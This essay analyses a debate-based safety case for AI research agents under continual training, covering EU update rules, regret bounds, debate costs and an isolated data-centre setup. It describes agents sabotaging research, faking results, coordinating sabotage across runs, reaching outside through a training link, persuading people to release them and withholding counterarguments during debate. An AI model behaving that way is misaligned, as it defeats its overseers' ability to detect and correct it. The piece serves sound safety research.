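The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a provider's later training as part of the same model's life cycle. Frequent updates therefore wouldn't normally create new models, but the provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing and reducing that risk throughout the life cycle. The guidelines suggest that a company modifying someone else's model, however, becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. With the 15-trillion-token model assumed above, a loop would pass that threshold after 1,000 cycles, or about seven months, if the updates counted together.

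The EU AI Act has a more specific rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. If such a system continues to learn in service, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification. The provider can therefore get a range of changes approved in advance, but it has to define that range before the loop starts.

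## A safety proposal that requires training throughout deployment

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent won't sabotage the company's research, for instance by faking results. The proposal comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Its argument holds only if training continues after the agent is deployed, whereas safety rules for frontier models mostly treat continual training as a risk to contain.

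The sketch is a safety case, the kind of structured argument that OpenAI now wants for its training runs, but many of its details are hypothetical. It assumes an agent somewhat better than people at research, so a human judge can't score its work just by reading it. Debate is meant to solve this problem. In the version Buhl and colleagues prefer, one model, Alice, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another, Bob, estimates how likely each one is to be true. If Alice claims that a new cache makes a program faster, her smaller claims might be that both versions ran on the same hardware and that the difference is larger than chance. A judge checks one of the smaller claims, and training rewards the debaters based on the result. The judge is usually a model trained to imitate human judgement, because people couldn't judge so many debates.

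### What the deployed system must do

A model that learned to debate honestly before deployment may behave differently when the questions change. It may also have been honest only because it was in training. Buhl and colleagues therefore want the deployed model to face the same pressure towards the truth as before, which gives the developer four jobs:

- Hold a debate on every answer and every action, asking whether the answer is true or whether the action is the right next step.
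- Retrain the model every $k$ steps with the same reward function as before deployment.
- Deliver each update to every running copy.
- Train a "checker" version of the model to assess each finished research paper, hold $n$ debates on the paper, and use it only if it passes all of them.

The paper check is strict. If a sound paper passes each debate with probability 0.95, only about 60 per cent of sound papers survive ten debates. If a false paper passes each with probability 0.3, about six in a million survive. These figures assume that the debates are independent, which they wouldn't be, because the same checker would tend to miss the same flaw every time.

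Buhl and colleagues leave open what counts as an action. It could be a single command or a whole experiment, and the choice affects both the cost of judging and the value of $k$.

### The low-stakes condition

The proposal uses a condition from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let $\rho$ be the most that one bad decision can cost, $k$ the update latency counted in decisions, and $T$ the total number of decisions. With a perfect reward, continual training should keep the total loss, compared with a fully aligned system, within the order of

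$$\rho k \sqrt{T}.$$

The product $\rho k$ is roughly the damage a model can do before the first correction arrives. Suppose CodeBot answers a million requests an hour and its worst possible answer costs a user one dollar. With a refresh every 90 days, $k$ is 2.16 billion requests and $\rho k$ is 2.16 billion dollars. A five-hour cycle reduces these to 5 million requests and 5 million dollars. At a constant request rate, the faster cycle cuts $k$ by a factor of 432.

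Because $\sqrt{T}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per decision eventually becomes small, but this can take a very long time. The model can't lose more than $\rho T$, so (ignoring constant factors) the bound is uninformative until $T$ exceeds $k^2$. For CodeBot on a five-hour cycle, that takes 25 trillion requests, or about 2,850 years. For a single agent that takes 300 actions an hour, it takes about ten months. The wait is much longer for a busy service because it makes many more decisions before each correction.

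A finer calculation is kinder. Imagine dealing out the decisions in turn to $k$ separate learners. Each learner gets $T/k$ decisions and always has feedback on its last decision before it makes the next. Each loses at most the order of $\rho\sqrt{T/k}$, so the total is

$$k \times \rho\sqrt{T/k} = \rho\sqrt{kT}.$$

Running 5 million learners is impractical, but in convex problems, where every downhill path leads to the best solution, one learner can do about as well. Its average loss over a year is at most about 2.4 per cent of $\rho$ with a five-hour cycle, compared with about 50 per cent with a 90-day refresh. The improvement is a factor of 21, the square root of 432. Neural networks aren't convex, so neither bound is guaranteed to hold for a language model, but both suggest that shorter latency helps.

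It helps much less if the reward is wrong. Buhl and colleagues give a version of the bound for a debate reward that leaves the model making mistakes in a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases:

$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T.$$

The added term doesn't contain $k$. If $\varepsilon'$ is 1 per cent, CodeBot gives about 88 million bad answers a year no matter how often it retrains. $\varepsilon'$ also grows if the reward goes stale.

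Faster updates also can't prevent a first disaster. Even if the model is retrained after every decision, one bad command could wipe a hospital's records. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails in settings where a single action can do such harm, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably be used in them. One solution they hope for is to hold debates on several candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. The judging would then have to happen before the agent acts, and the amount of it would be multiplied by the number of candidates.

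### The cost of judging every answer

If a debate takes $d$ tokens for each token of the answer, judging every answer multiplies the generation bill by about $1+d$. A debate of fixed length therefore raises the bill proportionally more for short answers. Suppose two debaters each speak twice, using 300 tokens a turn, or 1,200 in total. The table applies this to the 2.38 billion dollars Anthropic spent serving customers in the first half of 2026, treating the whole sum as the cost of generation.

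| Length of answer | $d$ | Generation bill | Added cost for Anthropic over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 tokens, a long chat reply | 1 | 2 times as high | $2.4 billion |
| 240 tokens, a short reply | 5 | 6 times as high | $11.9 billion |
| 60 tokens, a single command | 20 | 21 times as high | $47.6 billion |

Debates with $d=5$ would already cost more than Anthropic's entire compute bill for those six months. Agents, which issue many short commands, would be the worst case. The estimate excludes the cost of each debater reading the agent's previous work, which could be substantial for a long session.

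The weight updates would cost far less than the debates. When $d=5$, the debates would add 500 per cent to the original serving bill, while training on 1 per cent of all tokens, including those from the debates, would add 4.5 per cent at the favourable training rate used earlier.

A developer could cut the extra cost at $d=20$ from 2,000 per cent to 20 per cent by judging only a random 1 per cent of answers. The sample would still give a fair estimate of the average reward, as long as the model couldn't predict which answers would be judged. But the developer would need 100 times as many answers to collect the same number of judgements, and would no longer be following the proposal, which calls for a debate on every answer.

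### An isolated data centre

Buhl and colleagues propose a two-part system for use inside an AI company, not for public traffic. An "oracle" answers developers' questions about research and can't run code. A separate agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for a fixed period such as 12 hours, receive something like a research paper and then reset the data centre. The proposal excludes questions that involve value judgements.

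The table compares this agent, assumed to take one action every 12 seconds, with a consumer service whose figures come from examples used earlier.

| | Isolated research agent | Consumer service |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in 12 hours | 3,600 per copy | 12 million for CodeBot, 200 million for Cursor's Tab |
| Data available for training | All of it, since the company asks the questions | Perhaps 30 per cent, after excluding businesses and people who opt out |
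| Copies to update | Those in one data centre | Thousands of machines, with conversations in progress |
| Effect of a bad action | Confined to the data centre until the paper comes out | Immediate, for a real user |

The cost also looks very different here, because a company could easily afford the debates. At the earlier price of 52 cents for a session with 50 tool calls, 3,600 actions would cost about 37 dollars. Even if debate multiplied that by 21, a run would cost about 790 dollars, excluding the experiments and the paper check. Buhl and colleagues expect such a run to replace one to two weeks of human work, which would cost nearly 10,000 dollars a week for a researcher who costs 500,000 dollars a year.

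Privacy is harder to work around in a consumer service. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the safety case and has since left the Institute to co-found the research organisation Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that agreements not to retain customers' data don't stop laboratories from learning from deployment. Even a brief look at how people use a model can show a laboratory what kind of data to buy or generate. Such data may be enough for a periodic refresh, but the safety case requires training on what the deployed model actually does, so similar data from elsewhere wouldn't meet the requirement.

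The isolated setting has its own difficulties. If the developer updates the weights only between runs, the agent can take all 3,600 actions before the first correction. If updates happen during a run, the training system has to be in the same data centre, where the agent may use the computing resources as it likes. Moving the training system to a separate cluster would keep it out of the agent's reach, but the link to that cluster would give the agent a connection to the outside.

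The reset between runs conflicts with training in a similar way. The argument requires that the model can't coordinate across runs, because small acts of sabotage could otherwise add up. If the reset erases what the model learned during a run, the training has no lasting effect, but if the new weights are kept, they carry information into the next run.

A low average error rate does not guarantee a low risk of sabotage, because errors may cluster in some runs. Suppose the agent makes mistakes in 0.1 per cent of its actions, or 3.6 per run, and successful sabotage takes 20 bad actions. If the mistakes were independent, 20 or more would occur in about two runs in a billion. But a model that took exactly 20 bad actions in 18 per cent of runs and none in the rest would have the same average error rate. Buhl and colleagues already assume that every error is as harmful as possible, but the calculation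 would also have to assume that errors can cluster in the same run.

### Later doubts about the proposal

When UK AISI posted the safety case on a forum, one commenter expected the set-up to fail because the debaters or the simulated judge would persuade a person to let them out. Buhl, writing as Marie_DB, agreed that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part of the sketch and added that the agent might interfere with the online training in the data centre. But she was more optimistic than the commenter that other safeguards could manage these problems for a useful period, while debate caught subtler sabotage.

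Another commenter worried that debates would lead the judges to questions unlike any they had seen. Buhl suggested keeping the questions similar and perhaps also training the simulated judges online. Training the judges online would make the engineering harder, because the developer would need a steady supply of human judgements. It would also change the reward while the model was training on it, although the safety case calls for the same reward throughout.

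*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls online learning a promising way to keep a model's performance steady after deployment. Its main concern is the reward, because debate may not be able to judge alignment research. A verdict on whether a model is safe has to combine many uncertain results that may share the same mistake. Suppose ten papers all find a new model safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, the theory has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and its being false would make them all wrong, then that chance is at least 10 per cent. Existing debate methods have no satisfactory way to account for this dependence between results.

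In the interview, Irving said more bluntly that none of the methods now used to supervise stronger models "definitely work at scale", and that current models can't keep up a useful debate for more than a couple of turns. He also called obfuscated arguments an unsolved problem. In experiments with human debaters at OpenAI, a dishonest debater could win with a complicated physics argument containing a flaw that neither side could locate. The 2025 safety case relied on a new form of debate that was expected to avoid this problem.

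Irving thought laboratories might accept safer training methods that were 2 to 10 times slower if governments arranged a temporary pause, but would find this hard if they were racing each other. If training slowed in proportion to the extra computation, debates with $d=1$ or $d=5$ would fall within that range, but debates with $d=20$ would not.

### The requirement with no working example

Companies already run systems similar to some parts of this one. Cursor does live retraining, Moonshot transfers weights quickly, and OpenAI monitors Astra's tool use, though without using debates.

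The evidence for debate comes only from laboratory experiments. Most of those that Buhl and colleagues cite use simple debates about reading-comprehension questions. Debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had read a text the judge hadn't, but that benefit hasn't carried over to cases where the judge and debaters have much the same information. An agent's debate about its own research would be much harder to judge than in either of these cases.

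The largest gap is the lack of what Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee, for which they have some early ideas but no working method. If Bob knows a decisive counterargument but almost never uses it, training can rarely reward it, and a false claim keeps winning. Suppose Bob would use it once in a billion debates. With 5 million debates per cycle, it would appear about once every 200 cycles, or six weeks, and one appearance would hardly change the weights. Retraining more often wouldn't help, because there would still be almost nothing to reward.

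One forum critic argued that a complete solution would be almost as hard as aligning the model, since the developer would have to get the model to reveal anything it knew that people could verify. The critic also doubted that a developer could tell when the debaters were good enough, because more training would probably always improve them a little.

Buhl and colleagues suggest a test in which the developer freezes Alice and trains Bob further to beat her. If Alice's reward barely falls, Bob probably wasn't holding back much that would have beaten her, so Alice's earlier success is more credible. But Bob might also hold back during the extra training. When training continues during deployment, every update changes both debaters, so the developer would have to keep repeating the test.
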